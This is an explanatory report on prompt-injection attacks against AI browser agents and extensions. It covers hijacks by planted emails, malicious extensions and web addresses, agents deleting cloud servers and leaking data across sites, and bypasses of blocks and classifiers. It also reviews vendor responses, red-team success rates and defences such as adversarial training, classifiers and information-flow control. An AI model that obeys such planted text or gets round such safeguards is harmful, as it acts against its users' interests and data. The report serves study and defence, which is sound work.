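Claude in Chrome had similar problems earlier in the year. In May, LayerX reported that the extension accepted messages from any script running on a trusted page without checking who had put the script there. Another extension could therefore give Claude instructions, extract information and have it act for the attacker. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described another flaw, found by Manifold Security. Claude's extension ran nine built-in tasks when the user clicked on them, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. Another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking" mode, in which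 Claude would read the data silently.

All these attacks require the user to have installed a malicious extension, which limits them, though perhaps less than it seems. In *AiFrame*, Zargarov traced 30 fake AI assistants in Chrome's extension store to a single operation with more than 260,000 users. The store had marked several of them as "Featured". Those extensions spied on pages directly and did not need to hijack an agent. Any extension that can read and change web pages is already dangerous, but controlling an agent also lets an attacker access local files, take screenshots and carry out long tasks in the user's name.

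### The Black Hat study

Zenity presented its full results in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. It had found more than 20 issues in browsers and extensions from five companies. It demonstrated attacks on Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. An email, an invite or a link was enough to start each attack.

The most destructive examples involved software on the user's own machine. Programmers often run tools and databases at local addresses that the internet can't reach, and these tools tend to trust whatever connects to them. Notebookcheck reports that Comet opened such tools freely, which gave the researchers remote control of the whole computer. Gemini and Edge tried to block this access, but the researchers soon got past the block. Gemini then deleted running servers in the test user's Amazon cloud account, and Edge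 corrupted a database.

Another technique has a more lasting effect. The researchers planted false entries in the browsing history, which the agent later read and treated as facts about the user. The entries remain until somebody deletes the history by hand, so the agent can still act on false information after the user leaves the malicious page.

Zenity Labs call Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested". Atlas could not reach local files or local addresses, it refused some pages, and it had the classifiers and confirmations that the WhatsApp attack had to get past. The ranking is plausible because the researchers describe in detail how much harder they had to work. But it is one team's judgement, not based on a common score, and it applies to a browser that no longer exists. ChatGPT's current desktop app can use files and other applications, so an attack that gets past its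 classifiers can do more damage.

Several of these researchers profit from concern about agents. Zenity announced a $125 million funding round in the week of the conference, and its account, Zenity (2026), ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. LayerX sold browser security, and Brave competes with Comet. They chose what to test and which results to show, and they had little reason to publicise attacks that failed. Their work also has some outside support. The Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (2026) lists PleaseFix as the year's best AI security research, and the prizes are well known among security researchers. Companies have also confirmed many of the flaws by repairing them or paying for the reports.

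Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury has argued since March that these attacks differ from ordinary bugs. In the Zenity Labs announcement, he called them "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". Zenity has a commercial interest in this view because it sells protection from outside the browser. But David C, who had no product to sell, had already reached much the same conclusion about prompt injection in general when writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

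### How the companies responded

Most public information about the companies' responses comes from the researchers, so the table below mainly gives their side. Where the researchers gave the date of the original report to the company, the table uses that date.

| Company | Attack | Response | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | BioShocking, October 2025 | Fixed | LayerX |
| OpenAI | WhatsApp messages, January 2026 | Acknowledged in February; no specific patch; general updates to protections | Zenity Labs, Gulf News |
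| Anthropic | Email attack, December 2025 and January 2026 | Classified as "informative"; unpatched in August 2026 | SecurityWeek |
| Anthropic | BioShocking, January 2026 | Tried to fix; patch failed | LayerX |
| Anthropic | Scripts from other extensions, published May 2026 | Partly fixed | LayerX |
| Perplexity | BioShocking, October 2025 | Closed without action | LayerX |
| Perplexity | Calendar invite, October 2025 | Fixed before publication; Zenity bypassed the block on file access twice | Help Net Security, Notebookcheck |
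| Perplexity | Instructions in web addresses, 2025 | Fixed in November 2025 | Particle.news |
| Microsoft | Instructions in web addresses, 2025 | Fixed in October 2025 | Particle.news |
| Google | Instructions in web addresses, 2025 | Declined as intended behaviour of low severity | Particle.news |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | BioShocking, October 2025 | No reply | LayerX |
| Google, Microsoft, Perplexity, Opera, Anthropic | BragJack, published September 2026 | Fixed | Ankura |

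The companies dealt with BragJack much more consistently than with anything else. Weizman received $20,500 in rewards for five flaws, including $7,000 each from Google and Perplexity. BragJack relied on ordinary programming mistakes, such as a badly protected test site, which engineers could find and correct. Even so, an extension flaw isn't always easy to fix. In *open sesame*, aicentral notes that LayerX repeatedly got round new controls within hours of their release, and argues that approval requests can't restore the isolation that companies removed to make the agents useful.

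The companies disagree about whether prompt injection is something to fix. Anthropic labelled the report it received "informative", which usually means that a company has noted a report but doesn't regard it as a flaw needing repair. Google called its case intended behaviour. OpenAI accepted that Zenity had found a meaningful risk and said it was actively working on resistance to such attacks. Zenity Labs concedes that no single line of code would remove the vulnerability. But it is still possible to limit what a hijacked agent can do, and a company that describes an attack as intended behaviour leaves its users with a risk that few of them know about.

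"Fixed" can also mean that a company blocked one particular page, retrained the model, or removed the access that the attack relied on. LayerX doesn't specify what OpenAI changed after BioShocking, or when. It is therefore unclear whether Zenity's similar trick of telling the agent it was in a test worked on Atlas before or after the fix. OpenAI told reporters in August that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and that the same protections now cover browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. OpenAI may well be right, but Zenity's write-up covers only Atlas.

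The table is a poor basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic has the most unresolved entries, but three separate teams examined its extension closely, and the table includes no comparable work on Opera Neon, for example. Zenity found that responses to its Black Hat findings "varied sharply", with some companies patching quickly and others treating the behaviour as intended. Its summary doesn't name the companies, so the table is missing Google's and Microsoft's responses to the destroyed servers and the corrupted database.

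Users also have to install the fixes. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) reports that BragJack is fixed in Chrome 143.0.7499.192 and Edge 150.0.4078.48, so anyone with an older version of either browser is still exposed.

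## How are models trained and screened to resist planted instructions?

Developers have two main defences against planted instructions. They train the model to disregard orders in web pages and emails, and they run classifiers that check what the model reads and, in some products, what it is about to do. Both defences have improved a great deal since 2025. In most of the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, their newest models resisted nearly every attack. But the results depend heavily on the attacker. In September 2026, one automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against a Claude model, and a stronger version of that attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model.

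### Whose instructions count

Training starts from a ranking of the sources a model reads. OpenAI's research on this, called the Instruction Hierarchy, aims for a model that can tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ranks instructions from the system (the company running the model) and the developer (whoever built the application) above the user's, and the user's above anything in web pages, emails or other third-party content. Third-party content should never take the agent beyond what the user asked for.

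If the developer of the agent that moves the dental check-up has told it never to enter card details, the agent should decline a user's request to pay a deposit, because the developer's rule takes priority. If a patient review on the clinic's page contains an instruction for agents to cancel the booking, the user's request takes priority and the agent should carry on with it. But a notice on the same page that the dentist is away on Thursday should change what the agent does, because the task depends on the dentist's availability. The model therefore has to use the page's text as information without obeying instructions in it.

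Zenity's newsletter attack on Atlas exploited this difficulty by presenting the WhatsApp messages as part of signing up. The agent's mistake was more about whether the messages belonged to the user's task than about whose instructions took priority. Ranking instructions by source also can't help when the attacker's text arrives as the user's own input, as it did in the BragJack attack through browser extensions.

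OpenAI tests the hierarchy with two kinds of prompt injection. In a "direct" injection, the user tries to override the system's or the developer's instructions. In an "indirect" injection, the only kind that threatens a person who sends an agent onto the web, an attacker tries to redirect the agent through third-party content.

### Training against an automated attacker

A model learns the ranking from examples, and the most useful examples are attacks that currently work. People can write such attacks, but slowly. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a language model that the company had trained to write them for the agent in Atlas. The process, known as adversarial training, works like this:

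1. The attacking model works towards a harmful goal, such as getting the agent to send an email or make a bank transfer.
2. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the target agent as if the agent had come across the text.
3. The simulator returns the agent's actions and its reasoning. The attacking model revises the text and tries again, several times, before it settles on a final version.
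4. OpenAI adjusts the attacking model by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour led to success.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that beat the current one. The new version learns to ignore the planted text and carry on with the user's task.
6. The attacking model starts on the new version, and the cycle repeats.

One attack from this process was an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. The user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. While working on that request, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

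Earlier automated attackers mostly got a model to produce a certain phrase or make a single wrong tool call. OpenAI says this one could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that appeared in neither the company's human testing nor outside reports. It could also read the agent's reasoning, an advantage over any outsider because OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to users.

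By 22 December, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a version of the agent trained on the new attacks. Zenity reported its WhatsApp attack about three weeks later. Its researchers may have done some testing before the update, but OpenAI still called the finding a meaningful risk in 2026. One round of training evidently did not eliminate the risk.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced the successor to this attacker, also called GPT-Red, in July. The main change is self-play, in which OpenAI trained the attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time. For each practice scenario, the company specified what the attacker controlled, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or part of a local file, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when a defender failed. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original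 task, since a model could otherwise learn to resist by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red could earn rewards only with stronger and more varied attacks.

OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial learning from text. The finished attacker could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and keeps it in-house so that criminals can't use it.

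In a copy of a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It had not trained on these scenarios. The result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at discovering creative attacks. Both claims may have been true when the companies made them, because automated attackers improved quickly in between. OpenAI's comparison also used a fairly old model as its target.

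GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real product with only partial information about it. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, built by Andon Labs. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. On the real machine, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

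Anthropic trains Claude in a broadly similar way. It embeds injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when the planted text sounds official or urgent.

### How much the training helped

In OpenAI's best-known result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user is the attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted in August that attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and external content, which is how they reach a browser agent.

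According to the GPT-6 Astra card, resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23%, presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79% for Astra. The attacker's success rate therefore fell from about one attempt in 27 to about one in 480. On direct attacks, Astra scored 99.99%.

Astra had been trained against the same kind of automated attacker that OpenAI used in this test, so the score may be a weaker guide to how it handles unfamiliar attacks. Astra did worse in an outside test by Gray Swan, a security company that runs red-teaming contests. Attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra attempts could explain most of the difference from OpenAI's own figure, but the outside test still found weaknesses.

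OpenAI also tested agents with a different sort of planted text, a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Agents could find the board during a browsing task on a simulated machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had described as its most robust model against prompt injection, followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed its instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% isn't a realistic rate for ordinary use. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's tests of attacks in browsing and developer tools, and evidently much of that resistance didn't carry over.

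Training can also make an agent less useful if the model starts to refuse anything that resembles an attack. OpenAI says it tested for needless refusals and loss of general ability, and that ordinary capabilities were unaffected.

### Screening what the agent reads and does

Training makes a model less likely to follow planted text but can't guarantee what it will do on a particular page, so companies also use classifiers. Anthropic's classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters Claude's input for things like hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When a classifier flags something, the product adjusts how Claude proceeds.

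Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes two layers of screening. "Prompt injection probes" check the result of each tool call, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on it. "Auto mode" keeps those probes and adds a classifier that checks the model's next action and blocks any that looks dangerous. At the dental clinic, a probe might flag the review containing the planted instruction to cancel the booking. If the probe missed it and Claude tried to click "Cancel appointment", the classifier could still block the click.

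Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both layers independently. The layers act at different points, and having both is better than having one. But one good cover story could fool both, because a story that makes a page look harmless may also make the resulting action look reasonable. Zenity's newsletter story got past several classifiers in Atlas.

Another method is to mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a way to isolate untrusted inputs. For example, a harness could put a caret between all the words of a web page, so that the model receives "please^cancel^this^booking", and include a standing instruction never to treat text in this form as a command. The carets run through the whole passage, so an attacker can't escape the marking by writing a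 fake closing tag. Microsoft combines spotlighting with standing instructions hardened against attack and a detection product called Prompt Shields.

Like role tags, the carets help only as far as the model has learned to respect them. They mark where a passage came from, but the hard cases depend on whether the user would want the agent to act on it. A harness also can't add carets to a screenshot without first finding and redrawing the text in it.

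Screening can also miss a place where text gets in. In 2025, Cato CTRL reached the agents of Perplexity, Microsoft and Google this way, by hiding instructions in web addresses. The attack's age makes it weak evidence about the screening these companies use now.

### What safeguards add

Anthropic publishes the clearest figures for a browser agent with and without safeguards, because it tests the same models both ways. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in three of its tests. The 2026 figures are for models using extended reasoning.

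| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, up to 100 attempts per environment | Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% with the original safeguards, 2.0% with improved ones |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% with the original safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones |
| July 2026, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
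| July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| September 2026, 110 environments, 10 attempts each | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |

The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. The 2025 attacker was a program that tried and combined techniques already known to work. The 2026 tests used attacks by professional red-teamers, in environments chosen so that the agent always encounters the attack. Opus 4.8 scored worse without safeguards than the older Opus 4.5 did, but the change in tests probably explains more of that difference than the change in models.

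Within a single test, the safeguards made a large difference. In 2025, the original safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension hardly helped, but an improved set cut the rate of successful attacks on Sonnet 4 from 10.7% to 2.0%. Switching to Opus 4.5 then lowered the rate only a little further, to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that a rate of around 1% "still represents meaningful risk". In 2026, safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from nearly a third of attempts to one attempt in 1,290.

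The most capable model isn't always the safest. Anthropic sells more capable models than Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate without safeguards in both 2026 tests. People who run an agent without the full safeguards, for example in a harness they built themselves, might therefore be better off with Sonnet 5 than with a newer or larger model.

The zeros in the last column apply only with auto mode on. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, but users in other modes go without the action classifier. Neither of Anthropic's 2026 cards gives a browser result for the probes alone. In the July desktop tests, where the agent directly used the graphical interface, the probes reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%. If the probes are similarly weak in the browser, most of the fall to zero came from the action classifier, and users in other modes have considerably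 less protection than the table suggests.

Even with auto mode on, zero successful attacks in 110 scenarios doesn't rule out a small risk. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an attacker might still be able to succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Anthropic has a separate classifier for requests related to cyberattacks, and when it is triggered, the older Opus 4.8 answers in place of the newer model. In the September browser test without injection safeguards, Anthropic counted 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 had taken over in 20 of them, although it took over in only 11% of all attempts. Attacks therefore succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 and under 1% of the rest. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the cyberattack classifier seems to have made prompt injection easier.

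Anthropic says that all the successful attacks were of low severity and that it is working on how its classifiers interact. Its November model, Claude Fable 5.2, still falls back to Opus 4.8 when its cyber safeguards require it, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to most of these results is that a defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025), which has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

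The paper's title describes the basic problem. A defender has to release a product first, and an attacker can then experiment with it until an attack works. A test with a fixed list of attacks leaves out this experimentation. Anthropic cites the paper in both 2026 cards and warns that fixed tests "can provide a false sense of security". Both companies have also dropped older tests because their models scored nearly perfectly on them.

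In Anthropic's September results, attack success depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which improves by practising on the test scenarios. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, the existing version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without the probes and 18.21% with them, and in both cases it succeeded at least once in every scenario. The stronger version succeeded less often against Fable 5.1, in 56.87% of attempts without the probes and 12.80% with them.

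Even the earlier figure depended on the setup. In July, Anthropic reported 0.56% for the same model against Shade in 40 coding scenarios. The difference probably comes mainly from the fallback to Opus 4.8, which the September test included for the first time. These were tests of coding agents, and no comparable browser result exists for the stronger attacker. But Opus 5 is the same model in a browser, so the lower figures are not very reassuring.

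The companies reply that they now train and test against attackers that adapt, which is a fair answer to part of the objection. GPT-Red revises its attacks after seeing how a model responds, so a model trained against it has been exposed to far more than a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic adds that the Shade tests deliberately give the attacker an advantage, because a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly where the agent will run or what the user will ask, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

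The point about detection is the weaker of the two. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent and practise attacks on their own account, where failed attempts do them little harm. Zenity refined its attack on Atlas in roughly this way. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation before it attacked the vending machine. An attacker's real disadvantage is not knowing the particular user's request, although a planted email can suit very common requests, such as "summarise my inbox".

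Some of the newer tests are also less adaptive than they appear. For the September browser test, red-teamers developed their attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran those attacks on later models. The zeros show that these attacks no longer work against the current models with auto mode on, but not what the same red-teamers could do if they spent a few weeks attacking auto mode itself.

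In its December 2025 post about Atlas, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says it aims to keep making attacks more difficult and expensive. The Decoder called Anthropic's score of zero for Opus 5 a big deal in light of that admission. The score is real progress, but it was measured against existing attacks, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's prediction about future ones.

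In the same post, OpenAI gave Atlas users advice on the assumption that some attacks would succeed. It told them to use the logged-out mode whenever a task didn't need an account, and to avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, because broad requests make it easier for planted text to influence the agent.

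## Can an agent keep one website's data away from another?

The more capable products that researchers tested in the first half of 2026 could not reliably keep one website's data away from another. Ordinary browsers separate websites with a fixed rule, the same-origin policy, but an agent that reads one site and types into another can carry data across. Several newer designs, nearly all of which exist only in research papers, restore the separation without relying on the model to recognise an attack. They do well in their inventors' tests, but most need somebody to label the content of each website, and some leave the agent unable to finish many ordinary tasks.

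### A bank tab and a hostile tab

Suppose a user has a bank's website open in one tab and an attacker's page in another. Both pages run scripts, the small programs that make websites interactive. The browser's same-origin policy stops the attacker's scripts from reading or changing the bank's page, and from reading the cookies that keep the user logged in. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as http or https), a host name and a port number. A script can read another page's data only if all three match, so the http and https versions of one address count as different origins. The policy still applies if the attacker's page loads the bank's site inside a frame.

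The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A user may copy an account balance from the bank and paste it anywhere, because the browser treats that as the user's own decision. An agent has the same freedom. After it reads the balance in the first tab, the balance stays in its history, and it can type it into a form in the second. Text planted in the second tab can contain an instruction to do this. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such text to a script that runs on the agent. The browser doesn't check this text against the policy as it would a real script.

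### Seven products compared

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined whether seven products keep one website's data away from another. The two University of Washington researchers ran their tests in late January and early February 2026. They assumed that some prompt injections succeed and asked what else in the browser would prevent data theft. They checked what an agent reads (frames, other tabs, hidden text), what it does on a page (entering text, running code) and what its chat memory carries from one site to the next. The table shows the results that matter most for moving data between sites. Atlas appears twice because its agent mode behaved differently.

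| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Types into pages for the user | Reads passwords shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in logged-in mode |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Through chat memory | After switching to agent mode | No |
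| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

To steal data, an attacker needs an agent that can read the private page and put text where the attacker can collect it. The agents in the first four rows can do both, and the researchers carried out the theft on Atlas. In their scenario, the user visited the attacker's page, which showed another website in a frame, and asked for a summary. Atlas followed planted text telling it to include the frame's contents in the summary and enter the summary in a form, which then submitted itself. The reverse attack also worked, with text inside the frame making Atlas leak data from the surrounding page.

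An advertiser's frame inside a page with private data is probably a greater danger than the private page framed inside another site. Sites with private data usually refuse to appear in other sites' frames, or appear there without the user's login, but their own pages may well carry an advertiser's frame.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection. The objection has some force, because the researchers tested whether agents obey a page by having the user ask the agent to do what the page instructed, which is much easier than hijacking an unrelated task. Even then, Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed. But Zenity demonstrated working injections against all four products that August, and the study suggests that once an injection worked, little else in the browser would have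 stopped the attacker.

Unlike the other agents, Claude in Chrome could run its own JavaScript in any page it had open, including frames from other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used this ability to make harmless changes, such as a new background colour, and to demonstrate how one website could forge the user's actions on another, though the demonstration did not include a working prompt injection. A hijacked agent could run an attacker's code as if the code belonged to the website. Anthropic partly offsets this risk by blocking the agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

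Agents with fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox has the clearest design. When the user presses "Summarize page", the browser sends the model a fixed request containing the main page's text and no frames. Text planted in the page could still make the summary false, but the model cannot open another page or send anything. In an online summary from April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure, and advise particular caution with Claude. The paper itself recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now.

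Edge fits the pattern less well, because Copilot read every open tab without asking. Edge's rating also depended on Copilot's inability to act. By August, Zenity had made an agent in Edge corrupt a database, so the rating applies only to the version from that winter.

One of the study's attacks needs no prompt injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats when answering a question in a new tab. If a user once asked the agent to read a phishing page that imitated their bank, the agent could give them the page's false phone number weeks later when they asked, "What is my bank's number?"

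### How often the data crosses

Wang and colleagues measured how often a planted instruction makes an agent carry private data from one site to another. In each run of their benchmark, published in June 2026, the user first gives the agent an ordinary task on a page with private information, such as an online bank or pharmacy. The user then gives it another on a second site, where an attacker has planted an instruction to reveal that information. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

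The benchmark pairs each of ten kinds of private page with each of five destinations. The researchers had to operate the commercial browsers by hand, so they ran each pair only three times, but the totals are still informative. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked data in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are high for handwritten attacks, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since trained newer models against stronger attacks.

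Atlas leaked data far more often when the second site was a Google form (29 of 30 runs) than when it was GitHub (12 of 30). The attacker owns the whole form but can only post comments on GitHub, and a request for personal details also looks more natural in a form.

Without planted text, the agents didn't leak data between separate pages, but data did cross when one page contained the other. The researchers asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page that contained a frame from another site and write the summary into a text box on the outer page. The frame's private data ended up in the box every time.

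SOPGuard, a proposed defence, extends the same-origin policy to the agent. It records the origin of everything the agent reads. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's and asks the user for approval if they differ. In BrowserOS, this reduced leaks to zero, with no measurable loss of completed tasks and 2% to 6% more running time. Its weak point is text that the agent has reworded or summarised, because SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify which pages that text came from. With the stronger models, the results matched human labels almost perfectly, but an attacker might also be able to mislead the model about the text's origins.

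Zverev and colleagues also found cases where matching origins is the wrong test. They had an agent copy a product's name from a deals website into a shopping search engine, which is harmless, but SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs. In another test, a direct message on a social network told the agent to put the user's private recovery email address in their public profile. All of this happened on one site, so SOPGuard didn't ask for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

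### Google's design for Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), which Google published on 8 December, describes two additions to the usual training and classifiers. The first, Agent Origin Sets, limits which websites the agent can reach during a task. A gating function sorts the relevant sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. The browser withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unrelated sites.

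Suppose the user wants to add a recipe's ingredients to a supermarket's online basket. The recipe site would be read-only and the supermarket's site writable. The user's bank would be in neither set, so even a hijacked agent could not read the balance or open the transfer page. Data from the recipe site could go only to the supermarket. An attacker might try to smuggle data out in a web address that the model composes, so a fixed check restricts such addresses to known public ones.

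The second addition, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model that examines each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives the user's goal and a short description of the proposed action, but not the page, so a planted instruction can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic rejects it and the main model has to plan again. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

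This design relies less on judgement than a classifier that reads the attacker's text does, but it still requires some. The critic is a language model and has less information than the model it supervises. The gating function also has to decide which sites are relevant, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google hasn't explained how it does this or how well it would withstand manipulation.

Google also started with a simpler version that tracked only the writable sites. That would explain why Gemini could still read frames from other sites in the University of Washington tests a few weeks later. Parker doesn't give an attack success rate or a figure for lost tasks. In August 2026, Zenity got Gemini in Chrome to delete a test user's cloud servers, so whatever Google had deployed by then did not stop every serious attack.

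### Plans made before the agent reads anything

Chrome's main model still reads the page before it chooses an action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the agent into two models. A planner receives only the user's request, not the screen, and writes a complete program for the task. A second model looks at the screen and answers the questions in the program, such as where a button is or whether a login page has appeared, but it can't change the program. The idea comes from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design for agents that use software tools instead of a screen. CaMeL also partly inspired Chrome's critic.

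For the dental appointment described earlier, the program might go like this:

1. Open the clinic's website. If a cookie banner covers it, close the banner.
2. Find the check-up and press Reschedule.
3. Pick a Thursday afternoon time and press Confirm.
4. If there is no such time, stop and tell the user.

A planted review with instructions to cancel the booking would have no effect, because the program has no step for cancelling. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that every action comes from a plan the attacker did not influence. It holds however persuasive the planted text is, as long as the attacker can't reach the planner and the user's request is trustworthy.

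The planner has to write its plan without access to the screen, which is difficult. Foerster and colleagues had it write programs that observe the screen, verify what is there and only then act, with alternatives for whatever might appear. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps never ran. Some tasks don't fit this approach. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from their manager requests, the planner can't specify the steps in advance, because they are in the email.

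### Hiding and labelling content

Most of a web page comes from the site's owner, so *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding only the parts that come from strangers. The agent sees labelled placeholders instead of reviews, comments and advertisements, and can still plan one step at a time. If it needs something from a review, it asks a separate model. That model may reply only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list, none of which can carry an instruction.

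Masking protects the agent from malicious instructions but not from false information, so an attacker can still get a "yes" to the question "Is this issue critical?" It also doesn't keep the bank's data private, because the balance comes from the bank itself and is treated as trusted.

Information-flow control deals with both problems. Software outside the model tracks where each piece of data came from, and restricts where it may go and what it may influence. Zverev and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built such a system, called SPIDES, for browser agents and published it in October 2026. Each element of a page has two labels, which record whether the site's owner vouches for the content and who may receive it. The user keeps a list of trusted websites, whose owners supply the labels. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

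As an example, suppose a user asks the agent to check their bank balance and then enter a competition on another website. The bank is on the trusted list and has labelled the balance as readable only by the user and the bank. The competition site isn't on the list, and its page contains a planted instruction to enter the visitor's balance in the form. SPIDES keeps a running label for everything the agent has read so far:

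| What the agent does | Has it read untrusted text? | Who may receive what it has read |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the bank's page, where the balance is a placeholder | No | Anyone |
| Reveals the balance | No | The user and the bank |
| Opens the competition page, where all the text is placeholders | No | The user and the bank |
| Reveals the text to see what the form requires | Yes | The user and the bank |

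The agent now follows the planted instruction and tries to type the balance into the form. SPIDES lets an agent enter data in a page only if the agent has read nothing untrusted or the receiving site is on the data's list of readers. Neither is true here, so the harness stops the action and asks the user. It would also stop the agent from going back to the bank and clicking Transfer, because SPIDES allows clicks on a trusted site only if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent.

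If the user had asked the agent to enter the balance on a budgeting website on the trusted list, SPIDES would have allowed it without asking. The budgeting site isn't on the bank's list of readers either, but nothing untrusted would have influenced the agent, so the transfer would presumably reflect the user's wishes. The guarantee therefore covers only attacks, and an agent that misunderstands the request could still put the balance on the wrong trusted site.

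The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The user must have accounts only on trusted sites, and those sites must be free of ordinary security holes. The sites' owners must also label their pages correctly, because SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trustworthy and public. A shop that forgot to label its reviews would expose its customers' agents to every reviewer. SPIDES also can't distinguish between recipients on the same website, such as a friend and a stranger on a social network.

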